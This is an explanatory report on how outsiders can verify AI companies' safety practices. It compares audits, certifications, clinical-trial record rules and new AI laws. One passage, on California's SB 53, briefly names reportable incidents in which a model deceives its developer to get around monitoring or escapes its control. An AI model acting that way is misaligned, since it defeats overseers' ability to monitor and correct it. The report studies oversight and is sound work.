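# Self-Kept Records and Third-Party Attestation as Evidence of AI Safety Practice

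## What counts as evidence of safety practice

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack. Outsiders cannot watch most of the work these policies describe, so customers, insurers and governments depend on some form of proof that it takes place. Factories, hospitals, banks and drug makers have long had the same problem. They keep records of their own conduct, and outsiders examine the records and sign statements about them. AI companies and their critics have borrowed much of their vocabulary from these arrangements, especially from financial auditing and product certification. The borrowed terms have exact definitions, and readers who don't know them will usually expect more assurance than the definitions provide.

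A typical claim is that a company tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a version of this, in which the models it covers go through evaluations before deployment, designed to estimate whether a model has reached a new tier of risk. If an outsider doubted this, OpenAI could show a dated log of the test runs and their scores, the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, or the written justification that, according to the framework, it prepares for accepting the remaining risk. Staff who ran the tests could describe them in an interview. An audit firm could review all of this and write a letter saying that the company follows its policy. Evidence could also originate outside OpenAI, from a laboratory that ran its own tests on the unreleased model, a cloud provider whose usage records show when the tests ran, or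 an outside team that repeats some of the evaluations and compares the scores.

### Three kinds of proof

The log, the minutes and the justification are self-kept records, which an organisation makes and holds about its own conduct. Staff interviews also belong in this category because the company is still the only source. The audit firm's letter is a third-party attestation, a signed statement by an outside body that an organisation's claims or controls meet stated criteria. The laboratory's results, the cloud provider's records and the repeated evaluations are independently sourced data, which are measurements or records made by someone other than the organisation being judged.

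An independent signer may attest to facts that all came from the company, but people often take an attestation for independently sourced data. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, distinguishes two kinds of engagement. In an "attestation engagement", someone other than the practitioner, typically the company, measures the thing in question, and the practitioner concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. In a "direct engagement", the practitioner does the measuring or evaluating. Both end in a report signed by the practitioner, and someone who sees only a badge on a website cannot tell which took place.

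Financial auditors work under fairly detailed rules about how far to trust a client's records. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1105* holds that evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and that evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. An auditor who uses company-produced information must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. The second option lets the auditor rely on a record because the system that produced it looks sound. Auditors don't need to be experts in document authentication, but they must do extra work when something suggests that a document is fake or has been altered. A careful forgery could therefore get through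 an audit that follows the rules. These rules don't bind a firm that examines an AI company's safety claims, but they show what a mature profession regards as normal diligence.

Some evidence falls between company records and third-party attestation because outside data reach the auditor through the company, such as a bank statement that the client forwards as a file. PCAOB (2025) gives guidance on a new rule for such material, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must then test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls over it are sound. A reply sent directly from the bank to the auditor, which PCAOB calls a confirmation, avoids this problem. When an AI company summarises an outside laboratory's findings in its own release document,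 readers are in much the same position as the auditor with the forwarded statement, because the company may have influenced which of the independent measurements were included and how they were described.

An audit can therefore contain all three kinds of proof at once, so readers can learn little from the label alone. They have to check who made each measurement and who handled it afterward. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, uses the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors have taken on.

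### Who checks, and what the check is called

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) provides the standard vocabulary for the checkers. The organisation that provides a product, or that is itself the object of the check, carries out first-party checks. Someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a customer, carries out second-party checks. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object, but the definition does not cover who pays the fee. A consultant who performs an internal audit on the company's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check. ISO/IEC list regulators among the second parties because they act for consumers and the public. A regulator or a large customer may have better reasons to check carefully than a neutral firm has.

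*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes an examination, such as an audit, from the attestation that may follow it. An audit is a systematic, documented process of obtaining records, statements of fact and other information, and assessing them against requirements. An attestation is a statement that the requirements have been shown to be met. Either can occur without the other. An internal audit may end in a memo that nobody outside the organization reads, and a manufacturer may attest to its own product in a supplier's declaration of conformity. The guide associates such declarations with cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it afterwards.

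In this report, certification means third-party attestation to a published standard. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent to do its work. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page that reproduces the current ISO/IEC definition, includes a note that the assurance from an attestation does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

Inspection means examining a product, process or installation and deciding whether it conforms to requirements, often using professional judgement. Government inspection is useful as evidence mainly because the inspector examines the product directly, as when the US Department of Agriculture inspects meat, and answers to the state rather than the firm. But according to Carnahan and Phelps, an inspection generally demonstrates conformity only for the items inspected or the lot they came from. An inspector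 who spends the visit reading the company's files is also only giving an opinion on self-kept records.

OpenAI describes its information security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001, a security management standard, and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accountant reports on a company's controls over a period. "Aligned with" is the company's own description and does not by itself mean that OpenAI holds a certificate. Both schemes, as the framework uses them, concern the protection of assets such as model weights and customer data, so an outsider could not learn from either whether the dangerous-capability tests took place.

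### How much confidence, and in what

Two examiners can sign clean reports on the same company after doing very different amounts of work, depending on the level of assurance, which is how much confidence the conclusion is meant to give the reader. The standard that the Malaysian Institute of Accountants publishes defines "engagement risk" as the risk of an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the examiner must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level, and then states an opinion directly, for instance that the company's account of its testing is accurate in all material respects. Limited assurance involves fewer procedures and leaves a greater risk. The examiner concludes only that the work done turned up nothing to suggest the account is materially wrong, which an examiner who checked little can say in good faith. The standard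 does require limited assurance to be meaningful, raising the reader's confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", but it puts no number on either level.

Higher levels of assurance also help protect against intentional deception. Brundage and colleagues, who propose a four-level scale of assurance for AI companies, expect audits at the lower levels to catch some honest mistakes but to be less likely to catch deception.

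The level of assurance does not specify what the examiner is confident about. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, distinguishes a control's design effectiveness from its operating effectiveness. A control has design effectiveness if it would do its job when competent people with the necessary authority follow it, and operating effectiveness if such people actually follow it as designed. Suppose a company forbids anyone to release a model until a named officer has approved its test results. If the rule covers new models but not upgraded versions of old ones, its design is ineffective even if the officer always follows it. If the officer signs the week after launch, the rule fails in operation.

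PCAOB also ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, reading the relevant documents, and independently carrying out the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. In its evidence standard, PCAOB notes that watching covers only the moment of the visit and that people may work differently when an auditor is watching. Testing over a longer period gives more evidence.

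Under the PCAOB's controls standard, it takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. One untested release is enough to refute the company's claim that it tests every model, while a dozen tested releases don't prove it. The standard also accepts that a control can be effective without operating perfectly each time. An auditor could therefore give a favourable opinion on the release rule in a year when the company skipped a test, and that opinion would be correct under the standard even though the company's public claim was false.

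### Three kinds of practice gap

A practice gap is a difference between what an organisation says it does for safety and what it does. In the testing example, the gap could take three forms. The company may have released a model without testing it. The record may be false, listing tests nobody ran, made-up scores or altered dates. Or the company may have run the tests and recorded them honestly, but the tests do not achieve what it claims, perhaps because they were too easy or because the tested version differs from the one on sale. The three kinds of proof differ in what they could reveal, even when everyone involved is competent.

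| Practice gap | Self-kept record | Attestation based on that record | Independently sourced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped the step | Yes, if staff noted the omission or left a visible blank | Yes, if the examiner's sample includes the missing case | Yes, if the outsider knows of the model and would have seen the test |
| The record is false | Only through contradictions within it | Only if the examiner finds a contradiction or compares it with something else | Yes, where the data cover the same event |
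| The step does not achieve what the company claims | Yes, to an expert, if the record describes the method in detail | Only if the examiner's criteria extend to results | Yes, through stronger tests or evidence of later failures |

Skipped steps raise a problem that auditors call completeness. The PCAOB distinguishes the assertion that recorded transactions occurred from the assertion that the accounts include all the transactions they should. An auditor who picks entries from the test log and confirms each one has checked only the first. To find an untested model, the auditor must start from a list of models and look for each one's tests, and the list is of little help if it comes from the people who kept the log. AI companies have many models that such a list could omit, including internal research versions, previews for partners and variants for single customers. Brundage and colleagues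 point out that an audit can correctly find that a flagship product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the same company.

They suggest guarding against false records by repeating a sample of the company's internal evaluations, and by using statistical signatures of models to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. These are good checks, but getting the same score on a repeated test supports the score without showing that the company ran the original test before the release. Showing that requires a date from someone outside the company, such as the cloud provider.

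Attestation has the most difficulty with tests that are carried out but don't work, because every document can still be in order. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic undertakes to commission a third-party review roughly once a year of whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. The review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company with diligent staff and useless tests could pass such a review. Anthropic separately has outside reviewers comment on the reasoning in its periodic Risk Reports, but they mainly receive a fuller version of the company's own report. They may well spot a weak argument, but a flaw in the underlying measurements would be harder for them to see. OpenAI concedes part of the problem when it says that it treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

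### Detection rates and false clean reports

Detection rates and false clean reports make it possible to compare studies from different industries. The detection rate is the share of actual gaps in practice that a form of evidence reveals. A false clean report says that an organisation was complying when it was not. If 20 of 100 companies skip a required test, and auditors catch 5 of them and wrongly accuse nobody, the detection rate is 25% and 15 companies hold false clean reports. The percentage of false clean reports depends on the denominator, since those 15 are 75% of the companies that skipped the test but only about 16% of the 95 companies with clean reports. The closest concept in the assurance standards is engagement risk, but practitioners judge that risk in advance rather than calculate it by counting errors afterwards.

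Counting errors requires knowing which gaps the examiner missed, and the examiner's own files don't record those. An auditor who reports five problems may have overlooked none or fifty. Both measures are therefore available only where someone later learned the truth another way. Researchers can arrange a backcheck, which is a second, independent examination of a sample of what the auditor examined, or they can plant known faults and see who finds them. Outside such research, the truth comes out through an accident, a leak or a lawsuit. A backcheck of a random sample can yield an error rate, although the second examination may also contain errors, and conditions may have changed between the visits. A scandal proves that at least one clean report was false but provides almost no evidence of how many others were.

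It would be difficult to count the problems that audits find from published reports on AI companies. The audits that Brundage and colleagues envisage let the company fix problems before the results appear, so a public report that shows no problems may follow an audit that found a serious gap, which the company then closed.

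## How ISO certification, SOC 2 and clinical trials use records

AI companies often cite ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports to reassure customers, while clinical trials offer an older and stricter model. All three depend on records that the people being examined write themselves. The largest difference is that drug inspectors can trace a reported result back to a patient's original chart, which a hospital may have kept for reasons unrelated to the trial.

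### ISO management system certification

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate firms called certification bodies audit organisations and issue the certificates. Many of the best-known certificates cover management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to pursue an aim such as product quality or information security. Certification bodies themselves follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets requirements for their competence, consistency and impartiality, whatever type of management system they audit (IEC, 2015). An auditor therefore follows the same steps at an AI company as at a furniture factory.

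A company seeking certification writes nearly everything the auditor reads. It drafts the policies, assesses its own risks, carries out internal audits and takes the minutes when managers review the results. It also applies for a particular scope, such as one product line or one office. According to IAS (2021), which accredits certifiers, the certifier considers whether it has the competence and time for the job and whether anything threatens its impartiality. It then accepts or declines the application, and documents its reasons if it declines.

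The initial audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditor reviews the company's current arrangements and judges how close they are to meeting the standard (Fenn, 2014). In stage two, the auditor checks whether the company has put the system into practice and whether it works. The stages correspond roughly to the accountants' distinction between design and operating effectiveness. During stage two, auditors interview staff, watch them work and read some of the records. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for appropriate sampling but doesn't set a sample size. At the closing meeting, the auditors have to warn the company that a sample leaves some uncertainty, but customers who see only the certificate don't receive this warning.

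If the company fails a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity, which is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. The certifier must verify that any major nonconformity has been corrected before it grants a certificate, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate while it has known faults, and the public doesn't normally see the list of nonconformities. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate, which gives some protection against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client.

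The certificate lasts three years. According to IAS, the certifier makes surveillance visits in the first and second years and does a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires. Amtivo's *The Three Year Certification Cycle*, a certifier's guide for its clients, lists earlier nonconformities and new activities among the items surveillance auditors check, and compares recertification to stage two in detail and intensity. An AI company might release several models between two visits. Auditors check only a sample, so they may not look at every model, and the odds of missing a skipped test can be high.

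Accreditation bodies check certifiers by reading their files and watching some of their audits. Accreditation is voluntary in most fields, so unaccredited firms can also sell certificates. Before relying on a certificate, a reader can check that it names an accreditation body as well as the certifier.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the management system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. A company using the standard must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them, and consider the effects on individuals and society. It writes a statement of applicability, listing the controls it has chosen and explaining why it left out any of the standard's reference controls. It also sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. If the company's procedure calls for a risk assessment before each release, an auditor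 could find a release that did not have one. The auditor would have much less basis for ruling that a test for knowledge of biological weapons was too easy, because the standard has no pass mark for such a test.

Certifying an AI company requires some knowledge of AI, which the general rules for certifiers don't cover. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). The British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (BSI, 2025), refers to a "new certification market" that needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. The standard's contents list has headings for conflicts of interest, access to the client's documents, and generic and specific technical competence (ISO/IEC, 2025). Two annexes on audit length fill about 14 of its 31 pages. One sets binding rules, and the other gives worked examples. A minimum audit time makes it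 harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter audits, but it can't guarantee that auditors spend the hours on the riskiest systems.

An accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 to judge a certifier. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025), certifiers can also use it as the criteria for peer assessment, in which they evaluate one another. Peers know the work well, but they have less reason than an outside body to expose a weakness they share.

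In its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic reports that it has achieved ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI management system, and describes accredited certifications as providing "independent validation of our risk frameworks". The announcement does not include the certifier, the dates or the exact scope. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certificate must state which activities, products or services it covers and at which sites, and the certifier must disclose the scope to anyone who asks. An outsider needs the scope to know, for instance, whether the certificate covers models that only Anthropic's own staff use.

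Even with a broad scope, the certificate would not be an assessment of Anthropic's safety framework. The Transparency Hub lists the company's capability thresholds, Risk Reports and work with outside evaluators separately from the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require any capability thresholds, so Anthropic could in principle abandon its own and stay certified, as long as it handled the change through its management system. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company has an organised way of managing AI risks and that an outsider has looked at it, but very little evidence that anyone tested a particular model.

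### SOC 2 reports

The AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, designed SOC 2 for companies that hold or process other companies' data. One report can satisfy many customers who would otherwise each want to send an auditor. Management writes a description of its system and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the company's controls are good enough to meet its commitments to customers. An outside accounting firm tests these claims and signs its own opinion, which gives reasonable assurance, a stronger level than limited assurance.

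The accountants judge the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and management decides which of the others to add. The criteria are broad, so two companies with equally clean reports may have very different controls. Under one criterion, for example, a company is expected to authorise, test and approve changes to its software, but it decides what the tests consist of and who gives the approval. The accountants do have to judge whether the chosen controls could satisfy the criterion, so a company shouldn't be able to pass with meaningless ones.

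A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A company could obtain one soon after introducing a rule, before anyone has had to follow it. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

Suppose a company promises to close a departing employee's account within one working day. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would obtain a list of everyone who left during the period, check that it is complete, draw a sample, and compare each leaving date with when the account closed. If 2 of 25 accounts stayed open for a week, the report would list them as exceptions, often with an explanation from management. The auditor would then decide whether the company still met the criterion, taking into account any other controls that limited the danger. If it did, the opinion stays unqualified, and someone who reads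 only the opinion won't learn about the open accounts. If it didn't, the auditor normally issues a qualified opinion, which accepts the rest of the company's claims but identifies the part that failed. Widespread failures lead to an adverse opinion, which rejects the claims as a whole.

A customer can learn much more from this list of tests and results than from an ISO certificate. But companies usually share the full report only with current and prospective customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public sees just a badge or a sentence on a website.

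In the example, both the list of leavers and the account log belong to the company. They probably come from separate systems, so someone who falsified one could leave a contradiction in the other, but a determined company could alter both. A careless auditor might skip the comparison and accept whatever screenshots the company or its compliance software supplies. Critics have alleged similar failings in reports arranged through Delve, a compliance startup.

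A SOC 2 examination also often excludes suppliers' controls, under what accountants call the carve-out method. An AI company's report might then cover who can log in to its systems but not the physical security of the cloud provider's data centre, where the model weights are. The report has no expiry date because it concerns a past period, but customers generally expect a new one every year. Between reports, the company may send a "bridge letter", which is only management's own assertion that nothing important has changed.

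Another accounting firm reviews a selection of the auditor's engagements, normally every three years, under the AICPA's peer review programme. PCAOB inspectors cover audits of listed companies and brokers, so they do not inspect SOC 2 work.

The usual SOC 2 controls don't include dangerous-capability testing, but management could add it to the list that the auditor examines.

### Source records in clinical trials

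Clinical trials usually separate roles that an AI company combines when it tests its own models. A sponsor, typically a drug company, organises the trial and hopes to sell the drug. Investigators, typically doctors at hospitals and clinics, treat the participants and keep the original records. They send data to the sponsor on case report forms, and the sponsor submits the results to regulators. If the sponsor altered the results, its figures would no longer match the investigators' records.

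The main international rules for clinical trials are in the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (European Medicines Agency edition, 2026), which regulators and the drug industry developed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It defines source records as original documents or data, or certified copies of them. Examples include medical charts, pharmacy records, participants' diaries, and readings from automated instruments. Investigators must decide before the trial starts which records count as the source and where they will keep them. This prevents anyone from later choosing the more convenient of two conflicting records.

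Source records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. For a blood pressure reading, an inspector should be able to tell who took it and when, and find the original figure, which the nurse should have written down at the time of the measurement. If the nurse corrects it, the old figure must remain visible. EMA's text also recommends avoiding unnecessary copying between the source and the reporting system, since each extra copy can introduce errors.

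Several clinical trial rules limit the sponsor's power over the evidence. The investigator keeps control of the essential records that the trial site generates. The sponsor should not change data the investigator entered unless the change is justified, agreed with the investigator in advance and documented. The sponsor also should not have exclusive control of the data in the reporting system, "in order to prevent undetectable changes". An AI company that runs its own evaluations on its own servers usually has exclusive control of the logs.

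In the United States, Part 11 of the drug regulations sets the rules for electronic records. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires systems whose access the record-keeper controls to have secure, computer-generated and time-stamped audit trails, which independently log when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. New entries must not hide old ones, and the organisation must keep the trail at least as long as the records themselves and let the government read and copy it. ICH E6(R3) adds that nobody should switch the trail off. People may modify it only in rare cases, such as when it accidentally contains a participant's personal details, and they must log the reason.

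An audit trail is good evidence that a record wasn't backdated, but it can't show that the recorded event took place. A doctor who enters an invented blood pressure reading at the right time leaves a normal trail. Detecting the false reading requires other evidence of the visit, or a pattern across many readings that looks unnatural.

### Monitors and inspectors

The sponsor sends monitors to check the trial sites. The US Food and Drug Administration's manual for its inspectors, *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021), notes that monitors may be the sponsor's employees or consultants. ICH E6(R3) bars people involved in the clinical work at a site from monitoring that site. Monitors carry out source data verification, comparing the figures the investigator reported with the source records. They may check a sample, and should adjust its size if earlier checks turned up poor data.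 Researchers have run trials to measure how much difference more intensive monitoring makes.

The guideline also encourages centralised monitoring, in which statisticians and other specialists check data from all the sites for odd patterns, such as outliers, missing data and "unexpected lack of variability". Made-up readings may vary less than those from real patients. Such patterns don't prove fraud, but they help the sponsor decide which sites to visit.

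Monitors are a useful check on investigators but a weaker one on the sponsor, who employs them and benefits if the trial succeeds. The sponsor may also commission audits from people independent of the trial. Regulators may ask for these audit reports when they suspect serious violations but should not do so routinely, because sponsors might then make the reports less candid. Where the law requires an audit certificate, the guideline defines it as confirmation that an audit took place. Unlike an ISO certificate, it doesn't show that the auditor was satisfied.

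Government inspectors have much stronger powers. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) explains that establishments must give inspectors access to all paper and electronic records within the inspection's scope, and to the computer systems that hold, analyse or transfer the information. Some inspections support the review of an application to sell a drug, some are periodic, and some follow a complaint or a required report of possible problems. The agency makes some of these visits without warning.

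Inspectors can check records that the site did not choose. According to FDA's *Part II Implementation*, the agency's headquarters can send them a sampling plan for consent forms, case report forms or specific data. The *FDA Inspections Guide* (2025), which the Ohio hospital group University Hospitals wrote to prepare its own staff, tells them to expect inspectors to compare the site's original data with the data FDA received, including the trial's main outcomes, side effects, departures from the protocol and laboratory results. Inspectors also interview staff and walk through the site, according to an FDA training presentation.

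An FDA information sheet (FDA, 2010), since withdrawn and replaced, described how inspectors could read medical records from before a study to verify that a participant really had the disease, and later records to look for side effects that the investigator should have reported. Hospital staff wrote many of those notes only to treat the patient. Investigators don't normally have to reveal participants' names, but FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators* makes an exception when there is reason to believe that the records don't represent actual cases or results.

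After a visit, the inspector gives the site a written list of any apparent violations and prepares a full report, and the FDA classifies the outcome. In the worst cases, the FDA can disqualify the investigator or reject the site's data. The finding does not expire, since it concerns the trials and practices the inspector examined. For drug studies, investigators must keep the records for two years after the drug is approved or, if it is not approved, for two years after the study ends and the FDA has been notified.

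FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* counts 609 inspections of clinical investigators that received a final classification that year. FDA called for no action in 484 cases (79%), voluntary correction in 110 and official action in 15. Inaccurate or inadequate case histories were among the common findings. Sites in the "no action" category may still have had faults, since an older FDA manual allowed it to include problems that were not significant enough to pursue. The inspected sites also aren't a random sample, because FDA chooses many of them for their importance or in response to a complaint.

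The same figures cover sponsor-investigators, who both initiate and conduct a trial. An AI company that designs, runs and reports its own safety tests is in a similar position. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 12 of 52 inspections of sponsor-investigators (23%) resulted in official action, compared with 43 of 2,775 inspections of ordinary investigators (about 1.5%). The difference fits the idea that separating the two roles helps, but it is only suggestive, because 52 inspections is a small number, the agency may visit sponsor-investigators more often when it already suspects trouble, and individual doctors may lack the staff that a drug company has for paperwork.

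The FDA also inspects the sponsors and research contractors who are supposed to check the trial sites. It classified 99 of these inspections in fiscal 2024, and the first common failing it lists is failure to ensure proper monitoring.

### The gaps each regime is built to find

ISO certification and SOC 2 are designed mainly to find skipped steps. An ISO auditor looks for missing parts of a management system, such as an internal audit that never took place, while a SOC 2 Type 2 auditor tests specific controls and reports each failure in the sample. Either auditor may find a false record by chance, but neither routinely has an original kept outside the organization to compare it with. Clinical trial inspection is designed to find false records as well as skipped steps, and it depends on investigators having kept originals that the sponsor could not change unnoticed.

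ISO auditors, SOC 2 auditors and FDA inspectors do not mainly look for steps that fail to achieve what the organisation claims. SOC 2 auditors come closest when they judge a control's design, but they use broad criteria. The FDA's scientific reviewers, not its inspectors, decide whether a trial's results show that the drug works.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | SOC 2 Type 2 | Clinical trials |
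|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | The company | The company | Investigators, who report data to the sponsor |
| Who examines it | A certification body that the company pays | An accounting firm that the company pays | The sponsor's monitors and auditors, and government inspectors |
| How they choose items | Auditor's judgement | A sample from the cases in the period | Samples based on risk, sometimes under a plan from FDA headquarters |
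| What the examiner issues | A certificate with a stated scope | An opinion, with a list of tests and exceptions | A list of any violations and a report, which the FDA then classifies |
| How long it holds | Three years, with surveillance visits in years one and two | It covers a past period, and customers usually expect a new report each year | No expiry date, but it covers only what the inspector examined |
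| Who checks the examiner | An accreditation body or other certifiers | Another accounting firm, through peer review | The FDA checks sponsors' monitoring, and answers to Congress and the courts |
| Practice gap it is built to find | Skipped steps in the management system | Skipped steps in specific controls | False records and skipped steps |

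## What AI laws and company frameworks accept as proof

ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 let an AI company decide whether and how to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Newer laws address these tests more directly, but most rely on companies' own reports. California and New York require companies to publish documents but don't require an audit. The European Union expects independent testing of some models but lets many providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028.

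### California and New York: published reports without an audit

The three state laws share most of their definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law counts only certain causes, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

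| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
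| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 lists ten topics for a company's framework, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights, but leaves the content, including any thresholds and tests, to the company. A company that promises little can comply fairly easily, and it can weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework.

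When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If it used no outside evaluators, it can report that. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months, but if it made no assessment, it has nothing to summarise. Skipping the assessment might well violate its own framework, but the state would probably hear of it only from an employee.

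SB 53 imposes only a narrow duty to keep records. A company may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the redacted text for five years. The law doesn't require it to keep test logs, raw scores or the minutes of a release decision, which an outsider would need to check the summaries. Clinical investigators have to keep such originals, and a careful AI company will probably keep them too, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about the company's compliance with its own framework. The ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, and old test records would help a company show that its statement was reasonable.

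Incident reports also depend on the company. For example, an incident is reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Members of the public may also report incidents, but usually only the developer could see such deception, and the developer decides whether the evidence meets the definition. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

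*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. The law's provisions for verification are much weaker. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or demand the records behind a summary. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

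Whistleblowers are the best source of evidence under the law that a company hasn't chosen to release. A developer may not retaliate against safety staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. It must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who raises a concern monthly updates. An employee who knows that a test never took place can report this even if no document shows it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents, and those employees must rely on more general laws when they report other problems. The state also has to wait for one of them to come forward.

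As first introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have made large developers hire outside auditors to verify their compliance and report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated further changes, which brought the text close to California's law, cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. She had signed the amending law by late March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

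The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same five-year rule for redacted material and the same ban on misleading statements as SB 53, but it is stricter in a few places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The 72-hour period for reporting an incident can start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so the company can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the law and may add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so it could require more of the underlying evidence without a new statute.

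### The European Union: outside tests and self-assessment

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. They can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

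Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to supplement their own model testing with tests by qualified, independent external evaluators. None of the three American state laws requires such independently sourced data. A company may skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also skip them if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The company decides whether an exception applies, and the Commission's AI Office can question that decision afterwards.

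The AI Act sets out two ways to assess whether a high-risk system complies. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration of conformity, which is a first-party attestation. Under the other route, an outside assessor designated by a member state, called a notified body, examines the quality management system and the documentation. Most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, education and credit scoring, need only internal control. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may choose either route if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. AI inside products such as medical devices generally follows the assessment rules for those products.

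Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the standards weren't ready.

The law firm Cooley points to two other laws that require outside checks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Vietnam's AI law requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

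### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. It copies much of the California law, including its revenue and computing thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers.

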